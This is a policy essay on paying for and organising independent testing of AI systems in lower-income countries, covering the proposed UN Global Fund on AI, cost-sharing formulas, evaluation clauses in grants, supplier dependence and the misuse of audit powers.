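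- The result covers a named version of the model together with its instructions and translation step, and it lapses when any of these changes.
- The testing authority shares the questions, replies and marks in confidence, as well as the final score.
- Each partner regrades a sample before relying on the result.
- A partner that finds a serious failure tells the others within two days.
- Every partner keeps the power to suspend the system in its own country.

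If the developer won't announce its changes, the partners can send the chatbot the same 50 private questions every month. Two nurses would each need about two and a half hours to grade the replies. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to repeat the full test.

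## Paying for capacity and dividing the cost

A six-person testing unit inside an existing regulator would cost a small country roughly $200,000 a year, including eight tests. The World Bank classes about 75 countries as low-income or lower-middle-income, so a unit in each would cost about $15 million a year, or $60 million over four years. The actual cost would be higher, since India and Nigeria would each need more than six testers and full audits cost more than tests. But even five times that amount would be much less than governments and foundations have announced for AI in poorer countries, and very little of that money is for checking AI systems.

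### The proposed Global Fund on AI

In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a global fund for AI. The Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to bring the least-prepared countries up to a minimum AI capacity within two to four years. That minimum consists of skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and participation in international cooperation. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, voluntarily and according to their means. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would run the fund, and independent experts would assess investments.

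At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion. UN India quotes him as calling this less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion a year.

No one seems to have publicly pledged money to the fund by late November. In July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it (Berker, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*, 2026). WAM reports that at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November he was still describing it as something he had proposed. The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no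 sum for the investment or the pools. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the fund.

The 2025 plan sets nothing aside for testing or auditing AI systems. It would train regulators to write rules, and an official could argue that regulators who can't test a system can't enforce rules about it. The plan also provides for "independent evaluations", but these would cover the results of the fund's grants, not the safety of AI systems. Evaluation units at $60 million over four years would take 2 per cent of $3 billion. Supporters of evaluation should ask for a fixed share before anyone writes the fund's rules, because getting one afterwards will be harder.

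They should also look closely at how the fund would pay. Guterres suggests releasing money when countries reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so the method can work on a large scale. But if the milestone is the number of AI services launched, a ministry that delays a faulty chatbot will lose money. A better milestone would be a service tested in its users' languages, with the results published.

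### What other donors pay for

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development comes to between $350 million and $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. These are some of the larger announcements they and the United Nations describe:

| Programme | Amount announced | What the money is for |
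|---|---|---|
| Current AI, launched in Paris in 2025 | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | AI in the public interest |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | People-centred AI |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million among 144 organisations | "AI for humanity" |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million | Health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries |
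| African AI fund, announced in 2025 | $60 billion | Infrastructure, talent and companies |
| Brazil's national AI plan, to 2028 | About $4.25 billion | AI development, with under 0.5 per cent for oversight |

Adding these figures together would be misleading because some are targets and others are spending. The United Nations warns that several recent announcements have no clear source of funds, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing even if the African fund covered the whole continent. The Anthropic and Gates sum includes grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's model. Credits cost a developer less than their list price, and they tie a country's services to one supplier.

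Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that grants from the first three programmes have so far gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, literacy and community engagement. Some of this work surely helps people ask better questions about AI, but it doesn't measure how often a ministry's chatbot is wrong. Brazil's share for oversight is less than $21 million over the life of the plan. That could pay for a lot of testing, though oversight also includes drafting laws and running committees.

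Some donors see the gap. A white paper that the Emirates Foundation and the UAE envoy Badr Jafar launched in September lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should fund because markets and governments won't. According to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), the white paper also notes that institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. A regulator that relies on such short grants can't offer testers a long-term career.

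One remedy is to copy how vaccines are funded. Donor governments have made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, so Gavi gets the money early. Guterres suggests similar bonds for AI, mainly to fund data centres. Testers would benefit more from the long pledges than from the bonds, because their salaries are paid year by year and there is little reason to raise ten years' worth at once.

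### Three rules for dividing $3 billion

If states did agree to fill the fund, they would have to decide who pays how much. People usually divide a common cost by ability to pay, by contribution to the problem or by benefit received. The moral arguments from need, harm and fair cooperation each lend support to one of these rules, but a treasury also needs a number. Three available measures produce very different bills:

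| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | $2.25 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | $1.65 billion | $0.98 billion | $0.36 billion |
| UN scale of assessments, 2025–27 | $0.66 billion | $0.60 billion | $1.74 billion |

The UN scale, which divides the UN's regular budget among its members, measures ability to pay. It starts with each country's share of world income, reduces it for debt and low income per head, and then applies a ceiling of 22 per cent and a floor of 0.001 per cent. The United States pays the ceiling and China pays about 20 per cent. A small, poor country such as Lesotho pays the floor, which would be $30,000 of the $3 billion.

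Dividing the cost by the number of notable models uses that number as a proxy for each country's contribution to the risk, on the principle that whoever creates a hazard should help pay to control it. Each model in the 2025 count would cost its home country about $28 million, whether it was a small research model or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. South Korea, with eight models, would pay $224 million, compared with about $70 million on the UN scale. France, with one model, would pay $28 million, compared with about $116 million on the UN scale. Each country's bill would also depend on which models one research institute considers notable, and governments would soon lobby the institute.

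Computing power measures both contribution and benefit, because its owners can train powerful models on it and earn money from it. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports that Guterres cited the American and Chinese shares of computing power when he spoke in Geneva about the concentration of AI. But these shares are based on where the machines are, so a country that hosts a data centre for an American company would be charged for that company's computing power.

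Benefit is harder to measure because it can mean profit or use. Suppose the world has a billion chatbot users and each country pays $3 per user. The small country described earlier has 56,000 users, so it would owe $168,000, more than five times what Lesotho would owe on the UN scale. A rule based on use would charge the countries the fund is supposed to help. A rule based on profit would avoid this, but most of the profit belongs to companies.

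Each government will tend to see the rule that charges it least as the most principled. The United States would pay about $1.6 billion less under the UN scale than under a split by computing power, while all countries other than the United States and China, including the rich countries of Europe, would together pay nearly six times as much. If the two rules were averaged, the United States would pay about $1.46 billion, China $0.53 billion and everyone else $1.02 billion. The UN scale alone is probably the most workable for states, because governments already renegotiate it every three years and nobody has to define a notable model.

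Guterres has proposed a voluntary fund, so no one would be obliged to pay. The American position makes a large contribution unlikely. In September 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A fund could give money without governing anyone, but its supporters would have to persuade Washington of that. Even a binding duty wouldn't guarantee payment, since the United States owed about $2 billion in dues to the UN's regular budget by early 2026.

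### Why companies might pay instead

Companies own most of the machines and earn most of the profit. If the cost were divided by computing power, the five American companies that own 71 per cent of the world's total would owe $2.13 billion of the $3 billion. Billing them directly would spare taxpayers who gain nothing from the sales, and would not depend on Congress voting for foreign aid. The companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, including those in poor countries, but most of that would fall on heavy users of AI.

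Guterres suggests that a consortium of technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. To raise $3 billion, the AI fund's initial target, the consortium would need $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. He points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and some other governments require airlines to collect that charge, and in nearly twenty years it has raised less than the AI fund's initial target. Because the platforms' donations would be voluntary, each platform would have a reason to stay out and let its competitors pay.

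Company money could also make testing less independent, because developers would be paying for tests of their own products. A pooled fund can largely prevent this if companies pay by formula and have no vote on which systems get tested or who tests them. Those conditions rule out another of the UN's ideas, in which companies provide services cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and talent. That exchange may benefit both sides, but it is a poor way to fund tests of the companies' own products.

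### The fund that helped save the ozone layer

States have divided a cost like this before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators. China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out. Their growing use of the chemicals could have cancelled the cuts made elsewhere, so rich countries needed them to join. China and India also had a reason to join, because the Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it.

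Governments agreed in London in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it in proportion to their shares on the UN scale of assessments. Developing countries accepted binding limits but got about ten more years than rich countries to meet them. The fund covers their "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a factory already planned to spend $1 million on a new production line and a CFC-free line costs $1.3 million, the fund pays the $300,000 difference. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group.

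The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus a promised $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

An AI fund could adopt the idea of incremental cost. The health ministry would pay for its chatbot and the checks that any careful buyer makes, and the fund would pay the extra $6,000 or so to test it in five local languages. Donors could see exactly what they were buying, and could defend that spending to a parliament more easily than a general contribution to capacity.

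The bargain itself would be harder to repeat. CFCs released in India damage the ozone layer above Ohio, but a chatbot that gives bad advice in Malawi mostly harms Malawians, so rich states have less reason to pay for its testing. The Multilateral Fund also pays countries to meet a duty measured in tonnes of chemicals, and no AI treaty imposes a comparable duty on lower-income countries. The United States at first opposed the fund, and made sure that the agreement set no precedent for other environmental problems.

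### The companies that pay for flu surveillance

Companies have also paid because rules required them to. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization's laboratory network. It had learned that companies could use such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians probably could not afford. Other countries sympathised, and vaccine makers risked losing access to the latest viruses.

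After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries share virus samples through a WHO laboratory network, and the makers of vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network pay WHO an annual contribution. The total was set at $28 million a year, half of the network's estimated running costs, and companies with larger flu sales pay more. Much of the money strengthens laboratories and surveillance in developing countries. Vaccine makers also sign contracts promising WHO part of their output in a pandemic.

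The Framework is not a treaty, but the companies have mostly paid because they get something they need in return. An evaluation unit in every lower-income country would cost roughly $15 million a year in total, and the Framework's $28 million is nearly twice that. Ten AI developers could cover the $15 million by paying an average of $1.5 million each.

Lower-income countries would have to find something to withhold, as Indonesia did. They can't withhold ordinary language data very effectively, since their citizens type it into chatbots every day. They could withhold two other things:

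- Replies that local nurses or lawyers have marked as right or wrong, which developers would find expensive to collect themselves. Countries could share these with companies that pay and still keep their test questions private.
- Permission to sell to public services. A group of governments could admit to their clinics and schools only models whose developers contribute.

The fee should depend on a developer's worldwide sales. A separate fee for each country would push developers out of the smallest markets, but they would save nothing by leaving a small market if the fee were based on worldwide sales. A developer could still refuse to deal with the whole group of countries, so the group needs a few members with large markets. A ministry acting alone would probably collect nothing and lose a supplier.

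### Making evaluation a condition of every grant and loan

Funders could act without waiting for governments to agree on a global bargain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose firm sells audits, propose that five clauses go into every agreement that pays for an AI system, including grants, development loans, procurement contracts and national budgets:

1. Independent evaluation is a condition of the money. It lasts from design through deployment, is as demanding as the system's power over people warrants, and has a line in the deployment budget.
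2. It examines what happens to people, and treats communities and local experts as the authority on that.
3. Funders add AI risk to the checks they already run on grantees and suppliers, and to their existing studies of whether programmes work.
4. The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
5. Money for evaluation goes to open tools and data that work with any model, not one vendor's.

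For the health chatbot, the first clause would have paid for a test in the national language, and the fourth would have stopped the ministry or the foundation from hiding a bad result. The third would save the ministry from setting up a separate bureaucracy. It would also cover AI, which the World Bank's rules on the environmental and social effects of its projects do not mention.

The clauses could raise a significant amount for evaluation without a UN vote or a levy. If funders reserved 5 per cent of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year, they would have $17.5 million to $30 million.

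Some evidence suggests that attaching conditions to loans and grants changes what institutions do. Lenders' rules helped create an environmental assessment profession. These rules include the Equator Principles, which a group of banks adopted in 2003 and which require borrowers to assess the effects of large projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also report that researchers' compliance with rules on free public access to their papers passed 80 per cent once funders tied it to grant payments.

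Under the Equator Principles, the borrower usually hires the assessor, who then has a reason not to upset the client. The principles also apply only to large projects, and a welfare model that cost $200,000 could harm more people than a dam. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's clauses avoid this second problem by tying evaluation to a system's power over people, but they don't settle who picks the evaluator. The national audit office would be a good choice in many countries.

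### Donors' terms and delayed services

Many officials in lower-income countries will see this proposal as one more condition from abroad. In the 1980s and 1990s, lenders required poor governments to cut spending and sell state companies, and the results left a lasting distrust of such conditions. A donor that demands an evaluation could also choose the criteria, send its own consultants and use a bad report as an excuse to stop paying. Rich governments seldom face such demands about their own AI, since few of them audit it thoroughly.

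Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the regions where the systems run to build and hold the capacity to evaluate them, so that the conditions don't bring back "Northern terms under a new name". That is the right aim, but none of the five clauses includes it, so a funder could adopt all five and still hire a firm in Madrid or London every time.

The objection is much weaker if the donor requires only a published evaluation. The recipient country would set the criteria from its own laws and clinical guidelines, a body independent of the ministry would choose the evaluator, and local testers would do as much of the work as they can. The donor should also pay for the evaluation with a grant, even when the project is funded by a loan, because otherwise a poor country would be borrowing to satisfy its lender. Patients also have interests separate from the government's. A minister who calls evaluation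 foreign interference may be defending the country's independence, or may want to hide the error rate.

Delaying a launch can harm patients. Using the earlier invented figures, the untested chatbot would cause 80 serious injuries a year, so holding it back for three months would avoid 20. If its good advice would have prevented 50 injuries in the same three months, the delay would result in 30 more injuries overall. A funder who insists on a full audit before any launch could easily do more harm than good, particularly where patients would otherwise get no advice.

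But a test doesn't have to take three months. Ten people could write the questions and grade the replies for the five-language test in under two weeks, while the local firm is still building the chatbot. If the results are reasonable, the ministry can open the service in a few clinics before the slower audit. Evaluation before launch should be strictest for systems whose errors are hard to undo and whose benefits can wait, such as a model that removes families from a welfare list.

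How much to spend on testing should depend partly on the project's budget. A $6,000 test is 0.3 per cent of a $2 million health programme, but 12 per cent of a $50,000 pilot. For a small pilot that gives planting advice to 200 farmers, a short questionnaire and a spot check should be enough.

If each donor used different forms, the few people able to do this work would waste time filling them in. Guterres proposes a platform where funders would coordinate and agree on common measures, and drafting a shared evaluation clause would be a sensible early task for it. A shared clause would also make it harder for a ministry to turn to whichever donor asks the fewest questions. However, a government in a hurry can usually find a lender outside the group, which the clause would not bind.

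## Judging whether the help is fair and lasting

A country may still be unable to do its own checks after the consultants leave, even if the donor attached an evaluation clause to every grant. Programmes usually report what is easy to count, such as workshops held and officials trained. An official who wants to know whether the help worked needs other evidence, and should ask for it before the programme starts, because much of it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

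### Five questions to ask of any programme

| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the risks to test? | Dated minutes in which local nurses, lawyers or users added or removed risks | A consultation after the donor had written the test |
| Who owns the test data? | A contract that lets the country keep, reuse and withhold the questions, replies and marks | A login to the supplier's website |
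| Will the public see the results? | A publication clause older than the findings, and at least one unflattering report | A brochure of lessons learned |
| Can findings stop or change a deployment? | A named official with the legal power, a failure limit set in advance, and a record of changes | A promise to consider recommendations |
| Will the work continue after the grant? | Posts in the national budget, and a test that local staff ran without the donor | A sustainability plan |

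Local people think of risks that outside designers miss. Digital Watch reports that at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women where gender inequality is high. Testing the tool's farming advice would not reveal this risk. An official can compare the donor's lists of risks from before and after it consulted local people. If the lists are identical, the consultation probably changed nothing.

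Test data can include questions, marked replies and real messages from patients. The ministry can own the questions and marks that its nurses produced, but it has no right to give patients' messages away. One way to keep control is to use a data-sharing platform like the Mozilla Data Collective, which helps communities share language data on their own terms instead of having companies take it from the web (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). The terms for test questions should forbid training AI models on them.

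Donors may want data in return for help. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) cites a ProPublica report that Uganda's health agreement with the United States gives American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years. The agreement calls for aggregated data without personal identifiers. American senators have asked whether companies could train AI on such data. No public answer has appeared, though the State Department says that neither the government nor private companies receive identifiable information. Anonymous data can still be valuable to a developer, so a ministry should count it as part of what it gives in return for the help.

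The ministry should set the failure limit before it sees the results. It might decide, for example, that the chatbot will stop answering medical questions if more than 5 per cent of its replies are harmful. Without a limit, officials who have already announced the service will find reasons to accept 8 per cent.

A programme can be worth funding even if it doesn't do well on all five questions. A university that builds a Hausa test set, for example, doesn't need the power to suspend a chatbot. But a programme that claims to protect the public needs someone who can act on its findings, however well it does on the other four questions.

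### How programmes fail, and the early signs

Some programmes rely on tests that the developer supplies for its own product. An early sign of this is that the ministry can't add questions or run the test on a rival's model. Suppose a developer supplies 300 questions and its chatbot fails 3 per cent of them. Nurses write 100 of their own, and it fails 12 per cent. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the nurses' questions may just be harder. Testers can check by running both sets on a rival's model. If that model also fails 3 per cent of the developer's questions and 12 per cent of the nurses', the nurses' questions are harder. If it fails about 12 per cent of both, the developer's questions probably favour its own product. The remedy is to have local people write at least a quarter of every test and keep that part from the developer until the test runs.

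Trained staff often leave for richer employers. If a third of a six-person unit leaves each year, fewer than two of the original six remain after three years. A donor should ask how many trainees still do the work a year later, and whether one person holds all the passwords. Some governments make trainees repay the cost if they leave within two years, but this deters good applicants and mostly delays departures. Better pay may cost less than it seems. A 20 per cent raise for six testers who cost $25,000 each costs $30,000 a year, and pays for itself if it keeps one more person each year whose replacement would cost that much in training and lost work. Training two people for every task helps the work continue when one leaves. If a tester moves to a local university, the ministry can still hire her by the day.

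Unpaid local testers are easy to spot when a budget has lines for software, flights and consultants but lists native speakers under "community participation". If a reply takes three minutes to grade properly but most marks arrive after 30 seconds, the testers are probably rushing because they are underpaid, at a few cents per reply. Programmes should pay testers by the hour at a local professional's rate, name them in the report if they wish, and let them stop when the material is upsetting.

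An institute with no legal power may run excellent tests that nobody acts on. Its director should be able to say what was done about its last serious finding. If nothing was done, the institute needs an agreement under which a regulator answers each serious finding in writing within 30 days. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the new AI safety institutes have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. The institutes' joint tests in ten languages only partly fill this gap, because they covered models rather than services that people depend on.

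Readiness scores rank countries on their preparation for AI, but a government can raise its score by publishing a strategy or appointing a committee, without anyone examining an AI system. Certificates have a similar weakness. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's processes and documents, not how its AI systems behave. Governments should publish three numbers beside any readiness score: how many AI systems the public sector uses, how many it tested in the past year, and how many it changed as a result. If a country's score rose from 40 to 55 but it tested none of the 30 systems it uses, the improvement was mainly in its paperwork.

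### The Anthropic and Gates Foundation partnership

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership. Its main purpose is to use AI in health, education and farming, so it would be unfair to expect a full audit programme. Anthropic does promise benchmarks and evaluation frameworks to help researchers, developers and governments understand how AI systems perform on healthcare tasks. Partners who help put a model into public services also take on some responsibility for checking it.

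According to George, Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for using its model, Claude, while the foundation provides grants and expertise. Vota (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding*, reports that Janet Zhou of the foundation told Reuters the design responds to governments' worries about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty". The checklist gives a mixed result:

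| Question | What the partners have announced | Not in Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the risks to test? | Work with health ministries on how to use health data | A say for ministries or patients in what the benchmarks test |
| Who owns the test data? | Open language datasets and public benchmarks | Terms for questions that ministries write or want to keep private |
| Will the public see the results? | A plan to publish Anthropic's "thinking and decision-making" | A promise to publish each service's results, good or bad |
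| Can findings stop or change a deployment? | Nothing specific | A failure limit and someone with the power to enforce it |
| Will the work continue after the grant? | Public tools that could outlast the four years | Prices after the credits end, and salaries for local testers |

Agreements with individual ministries may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders can't tell unless the parties publish them.

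Anthropic will also help to write tests of its own products. In farming, for instance, it plans to create "benchmarks to evaluate how our models perform" and release them as public goods. Public release reduces the conflict of interest, because universities and competitors can examine the questions and point out gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* argues that truly open benchmarks and datasets could improve every AI system in global health and education, not only Claude. Few vendor programmes offer that benefit, but each ministry still needs its own private test questions.

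Credits pay for very little of this work, because nearly all the cost of a test like the five-language one goes to people who write questions and grade replies. The foundation's grants could pay those people. The Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* page describes a separate scheme, with the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, that supports locally led evaluations of health AI tools for low- and middle-income countries. Evaluating every patient-facing service from the Anthropic partnership this way, and agreeing in advance to publish the results, would provide most of what the table shows is missing.

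### Does it concentrate dependence on one supplier?

For decades, donor countries required recipients to spend aid on the donors' own goods. George cites OECD estimates that such tied aid can raise a project's cost by 15 to 30 per cent. She argues that credits usable with only one supplier create "de facto tying", even though the ministry can still buy from someone else. She doesn't estimate the extra cost for AI, and the old figures may not apply to it.

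Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic, signed in February, prompted the same dispute. In *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* (Harris, 2026), the researcher Ayantola Alayande calls the agreement "market capture" and warns that training government coders on one company's tool will lock the country in. The law professor Anupam Chander replies that access to recent models builds capacity, though he also tells Rwanda to guard its data. Chander seems right about the coders, who could probably learn a competitor's tool within weeks. Alayande's worry applies better to a health ministry that rebuilds its records and procedures around one model, because it could need years to undo the change.

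A service that costs little as a small pilot can become expensive when it expands. At the token prices and allowances used for the five-language test, 100,000 chatbot replies a year would cost about $4,000. Ten million replies would cost $400,000, twice the yearly budget of the six-person testing unit. A ministry that expands a free service should know who will pay when the credits run out.

Supply can also stop suddenly, as it did under the American export order of June 2026. Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable until 1 July, and Vota notes that the company warns investors in its prospectus that this could happen again. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so most public services built on them probably kept running. A second American supplier would protect a ministry against a price rise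 or a bankruptcy, but protection against a broader order from Washington requires an open-weight model that the ministry has already tested.

Vota concedes that global health has unusual influence at Anthropic, since the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative chairs the trust that helps to govern the company, but adds that nothing in its filings obliges anyone to spend money in a low-income country. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, proposes firmer protection through public disclosure of such deals, standard terms on prices and the retirement of models, and outside review before a government builds essential work on a commercial system. A ministry can also prepare to change suppliers. Once a year, it could run a copy of the chatbot on another supplier's model and test the copy with the ministry's private questions.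 Even if the copy failed, the ministry would learn what changing suppliers would involve.

Losing a donor is harder to rehearse. The Pan African Review treats the recent instability at USAID, the American aid agency, as a warning against relying on outside money for AI. One remedy is for the government to take over the unit's $200,000 budget on a fixed schedule. It could pay a fifth in the first year and raise its share by a fifth each year, until it pays the full budget from the fifth year. If it misses the first $40,000 payment, the donor learns early that the unit is unlikely to last.

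### When a government might misuse the power to audit

Honest regulators need access to evidence, but a repressive government can use that access against its citizens. A security service that obtained the health chatbot's logs could look for women who had asked about abortion or for people treated after a protest. A ministry could also use safety tests for censorship, by defining criticism of the president as harmful content and failing any model that doesn't refuse to produce it. Sofi describes surveillance systems in Africa that companies sold as public-safety tools and that governments have already used to track political opponents.

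Withholding all help doesn't remove these dangers, because such a government can buy surveillance tools elsewhere, and its patients still get bad advice about malaria. But a donor who pays for access to the logs shares responsibility for what officials do with them. Different kinds of help carry very different risks, so the donor can separate them:

- Question sets about drug doses, and the results of running them, contain no personal data. A donor can usually support these even under a repressive government.
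- Tests of political content need public criteria. They should also include lawful criticism of the government and count a refusal to discuss it as a failure.
- Real messages should stay with a body that the security services don't control. The regulator would receive counts and samples without names, and would need a court order for anything more.
- A donor should not pay for unrestricted access to logs where courts can't or won't enforce such limits.

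Removing names does not always keep people anonymous. If a district has one clinic and three people there asked about HIV, a local official may be able to guess who they are. Auditors can withhold figures for groups smaller than, say, 20, though this hides some failures in the smallest language communities.

Written laws are weak evidence that these limits will hold. A donor can learn more by checking whether a court has ruled against the security services in recent years, whether they obeyed, and whether the audit body has ever published something a minister disliked. Governments also change, so the donor should release money in stages and keep the right to stop. Because rich countries have security services too, a donor should accept the same limits on any data it takes home.

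### Withhold help, set conditions or fund someone else?

Withholding help is right when the help itself would cause harm, as with unrestricted logs. Withholding it as a general sanction mostly hurts patients, because a government that doesn't want scrutiny loses little when nobody funds the testers.

Conditions work best when the government wants something else from the donor and the donor can check that the government complied. A $6,000 grant for a test doesn't give a donor the influence that a loan for a hospital system would. A government that accepts conditions reluctantly may also build an institute and then ignore it. Conditions should therefore be few and easy to check, such as publishing the result within 60 days.

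Universities and civil society groups are the natural alternative where the government is hostile or uninterested. According to Digital Watch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued at the network's launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own oversight institutes soon, and that independent groups work close enough to real deployments to see risks that laboratories miss. The Buenos Aires lawsuit over facial recognition supports her argument, because two such groups brought it and exposed unlawful searches by the police.

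These groups lack legal power, and their work is hard to extend. Chair said Masakhane works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. A government can also cut off their money. From 2009 to 2019, Ethiopian law barred organisations from working on human rights if more than 10 per cent of their funds came from abroad. A group that hopes for a second grant from a company or foundation may also soften its criticism of that funder. Having several funders is safer than having one, and the grant should state that the group can publish without anyone's approval.

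Where a regulator is willing and courts work, a donor should fund both the regulator and at least one independent group that can check it. Under a repressive government, the independent group should get most of the money, provided its staff judge that they can do the work safely.

### Do UN plans deepen dependence on dominant firms?

Bradley McNeil, writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that the proposed Global Fund on AI could strengthen the companies whose power it is supposed to offset. His reasoning is roughly this:

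1. The fund would help more countries adopt AI.
2. Dominant firms control the chips, cloud services and models that adoption requires.
3. They may also contribute to the fund in kind, with computing, models and training.
4. So countries would gain access to AI while becoming more dependent on these firms.

He adds that even a domestic data centre can run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The UN's scientific panel gives him some support, warning that countries relying on foreign systems may gain access while "losing practical control". iAfrica reports that draft AI policies in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya also identify dependence on American technology companies as a threat.

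Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told Rest of World that digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". The case for accepting help with testing is even stronger, because people already use these systems. If a health ministry refuses a chatbot developer's test results on principle, its patients will continue to use the chatbot and the ministry will know less about it. South Africa has already seen AI used before anyone checked it. iAfrica reports that the country withdrew a draft AI policy in April because the AI tools used to help write it had invented citations.

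McNeil's argument is persuasive about infrastructure, because a country that accepts a free cloud platform finds it harder to switch suppliers. It is much less persuasive about evaluation, because a private test that runs on any model makes it easier to leave a bad supplier. A company can safely provide access to its own model, its past test results and engineers who answer questions, since testers need these from it anyway. But it should not choose the test questions, hold the only copy of the results or be the only supplier whose model the testers learn to use. Cash paid into a pooled fund avoids most of these problems, but a country that waits for the fund could spend years with untested systems. Until the fund is available, the country can accept a developer's credits for a test and use some of them to show where that developer's model fails.
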